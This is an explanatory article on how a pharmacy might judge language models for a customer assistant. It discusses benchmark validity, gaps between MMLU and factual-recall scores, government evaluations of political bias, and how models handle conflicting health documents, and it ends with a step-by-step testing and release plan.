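The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many tests published by AI companies. But it shows why a benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. Medical exam questions may have a similar problem, because they state all the relevant facts about a patient, while customers often leave some out.

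A targeted test measures its subject more directly than a broad benchmark does, since a question about the paracetamol limit tests knowledge of that limit. It can still have poor construct validity if the pharmacy draws a broader conclusion from it, because a model that states the limit correctly may still approve a ninth tablet that exceeds it.

#### Estimating capabilities from scores

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to measure how scores relate to capabilities. Psychologists often assume that a few hidden abilities explain a person's results on many tests, and they estimate those abilities from the correlations between those results. When researchers apply this method to language models, the main "ability" they find tends to be a stand-in for the model's size. Computer scientists instead predict scores from size, but their method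 ignores measurement error, such as mistakes in an answer key.

Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model where a language model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its benchmark scores, with some error. When Kearns applied it to results from a public leaderboard, the factor that seemed to represent size no longer appeared. The combined model was also more accurate than the computer scientists' method at predicting scores on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it.

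This master's thesis is useful here mainly because it shows that an average score can largely reflect a model's size. Size does matter for factual knowledge, but a pharmacy can usually find out a model's approximate size, or at least its price, without a benchmark. The thesis used only one leaderboard, so it doesn't give a validity figure for MMLU that a pharmacy could look up. Methods of this kind also can't estimate whether a model has one particular fact right, because a single fact isn't a capability.

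### Searching existing benchmarks for gaps

A benchmark can also have poor content validity, meaning that its questions cover only part of what it claims to measure. BenchBrowser, the tool that finds existing benchmark questions for a described use, helps reveal such gaps. Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad skills and used the tool to search for six variants of each. When they searched for questions about writing a function, 87% of the results were fully relevant for Python but only 10% for Go. A high score for "programming" may therefore give little evidence about Go.

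A simple keyword search gave a similar pattern, so the gaps seem to be in the benchmarks rather than in the tool. A pharmacist could search the benchmarks for "paracetamol doses for adults", then for children, then for people with liver disease. If the last search returned almost nothing useful, no published medical score would be good evidence of how well a model answers questions about customers with liver disease.

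Diddee and colleagues also tested whether questions on the same topic rank models in the same order. For questions about Hinduism, some models near the top on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell almost to the bottom on another set of questions. The second set included items that asked the model to continue a passage about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, which requires a different skill from the knowledge test. Similarly, asking a model to continue a first-aid article is a poor test of whether it knows the correct dose.

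The tool's judgments of relevance need checking. For one group of uses, human reviewers rated the relevance of the results at 0.58 out of 1 on average, while the judging model's average rating was 0.88. The reviewers also often disagreed with one another. A pharmacist should read the questions before deciding that a topic is well covered.

### A high MMLU score beside low factual recall

A model's score on a broad benchmark can be far from its score on a test of factual recall, as with the two gpt-oss models. The table gives OpenAI's results at the highest reasoning setting where it reports one. SimpleQA consists of short questions about obscure facts, which the models answered without web search.

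| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025, no tools) | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| MMLU | 90.0% | 85.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond, no tools) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| SimpleQA, incorrect | 78.2% | 91.4% |

OpenAI attributes the low SimpleQA scores to the limited world knowledge of small models, and the comparison between the two models supports this. The larger model, which has almost six times as many parameters, answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly but scored less than a point higher on the maths problems.

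The format and difficulty of the questions also contribute. MMLU offers four options, so a model can rule out wrong ones or guess. Reasoning helps with many of its questions, whereas a model has to recall a fact like the founding date of a small town. SimpleQA's facts are also much more obscure than most of MMLU's.

A score of 16.8% therefore doesn't mean that gpt-oss-120b would probably get the paracetamol limit wrong. That limit is common in training text, and neither score shows whether the model knows it. A pharmacy may be more concerned about the share of incorrect answers. The larger model declined only about 5% of the questions and the smaller one about 2%, so when they didn't answer correctly, both usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. MMLU doesn't measure this, because it gives no credit for declining.

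MMLU scores also depend on who ran the test. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports 66% for the larger model and 69% for the smaller one. OpenAI reports 85.9% for the larger model even at the lowest reasoning setting, and CAISI measured gpt-oss at 85.5% on the harder MMLU-Pro. The smaller model's lead therefore seems more likely to come from how the researchers ran the models or read their answers, although the paper treats it as a challenge to the usual link between size and performance. A pharmacy that took one model's score from OpenAI and the other's from this paper could easily choose the wrong model.

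### Official evaluations that use both

CAISI's reports on Chinese models combine broad benchmarks with questions about particular political claims. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports results from 19 benchmarks run on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Evaluators also checked the models' answers for Chinese Communist Party narratives they considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American models did.

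The contrast was clearer in CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5 scored 89.8%, so the benchmark gave almost no reason to prefer either. But when evaluators asked Kimi politically sensitive questions in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

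An evaluator who asked only in English would have missed most of the problem. A pharmacy with many Polish-speaking customers has the same reason to test its critical claims in Polish.

These results come from a government that regards the companies' home country as a rival, and its evaluators chose which narratives to test. Agreeing with a talking point is also not quite the same as making a factual error. A reader would need the list of narratives and the grading rules to judge how serious the 26% is. Whoever writes a targeted test has similar influence over its result, which is a good reason to record a source for every claim.

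Improving a targeted test can also make its scores harder to compare over time. CAISI added questions between the two evaluations and warns that the scores are not directly comparable. A pharmacy that adds claims to its list should report results on the old claims separately. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a lower score reflects a worse model or a harder test.

### Do documents make stored facts unimportant?

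When models could search the right guidance, most scored above 95% on PubHealthBench's multiple-choice questions. This is good evidence for part of the argument that testing the facts in a deployed assistant's weights is a waste of time because it can look everything up.

But documents can be wrong or out of date, and two documents can disagree. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) tested what models do in these cases. They collected 920 pairs of web documents that gave opposite answers to yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. They used scientific evidence to determine the right answer to each question. The table shows the accuracy of four models with different documents in the prompt.

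| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

A correct document helped three of the four models a great deal, while an incorrect one made all four worse. When given both documents, GPT-4o scored 13 points higher if the correct one came first. A pharmacy with both a current leaflet and an old one in its folder could therefore get different answers depending on which the search tool returns first.

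The experiment's figures are hard to apply directly. The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of the cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored almost as well as GPT-4o did without documents. The prompts also told the models to answer from the documents, so a model that repeated an incorrect document's answer was following its instructions. The models tested are older, and current ones may handle conflicts better.

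Still, GPT-4o gave the right answer 64.5% of the time when its only document was wrong. The high share of "no" answers could explain part of this, but the model may also have rejected some documents because they contradicted what it had learned in training. If so, accurate facts learned in training give some protection against a bad document. Outdated ones can do harm if the model uses them instead of a new leaflet.

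The pharmacy can test for both problems. In a private copy of the deployment, it can replace the leaflet with one that gives a lower, made-up limit and see whether the assistant uses that limit. It can then supply the current and outdated leaflets together, in both orders. The assistant should use the current one or point out the conflict.

Broad medical benchmarks would not have predicted how well models use documents. Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further medical training. It scored 63.0% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and Llama scored 60.3%. But Zhang and colleagues found that the two models differed by 21 points when the prompt included a correct document and by 23 points when it included an incorrect one.

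### Official guidance on choosing tests

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and what they want to measure before they look for benchmarks. They should then read some of the questions themselves and write down whether each benchmark measures the ability directly, measures something related, or predicts a result they care about.

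The guidance also covers saturation, the risk that models have trained on the questions, and whether the format matches real use. It recommends grading every model's answers by the same rules when comparing models. The prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Evaluators should check automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample.

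The document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it doesn't cover writing new ones. It suggests a "layered" approach that combines automated tests with other methods. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide for a wider audience that includes organisations deploying AI. It says that benchmark evaluations can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise.

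A newer draft from NIST comes closer to what a pharmacy needs because it sets out a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". The comment period ended in October, so the final version may differ.

### An order of work

An organisation can use broad benchmarks where they are cheap and informative, and save expert time for its own claims. For the pharmacy, the work might go like this:

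1. Write the claim list, and decide which wrong answers will block release. Doing this before seeing any scores makes it harder to excuse a failure later.
2. Search existing benchmarks for the assistant's main uses, and read a sample of the questions. Note which customers or medicines they leave out.
3. Use broad scores to choose three or four candidate models. Take all the scores for a given benchmark from one evaluator, and prefer tests with private questions.
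4. Run the targeted test on each candidate with the pharmacy's instructions, leaflets and search tool. Include task questions as well as direct probes.
5. Test the best candidate with missing, outdated and conflicting leaflets.
6. Run a broad benchmark on the exact version that customers will use, and save the answer to every question. The model should score well above guessing, with some room left to improve, so that the score can move in either direction.
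7. After every update, repeat the broad benchmark and the questions about critical claims, and compare the answers with the saved ones.

A few hundred questions from several subjects could serve as the broad benchmark in the sixth step instead of MMLU. They would cost less to run and still reveal serious damage, but they would miss smaller losses. The table lists suggested responses to the results after an update.

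| Broad score | Critical claims | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | All correct | Release, and keep checking real conversations for claims to add |
| Steady | One wrong | Block release, and look for a cause that affects that fact, such as an old leaflet or an edit |
| Clearly lower | All correct | Ask the hosting company what changed, and test more claims before release |
| Clearly lower | Several wrong | Return to the previous version |

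The results are probably hardest to act on when the new version's benchmark score is lower but it still gets every critical claim right, because the pharmacy has no wrong answer to show the hosting company. The pharmacy could keep the old version running while a pharmacist writes questions about less common medicines, since a damaged model tends to lose rarer facts first.
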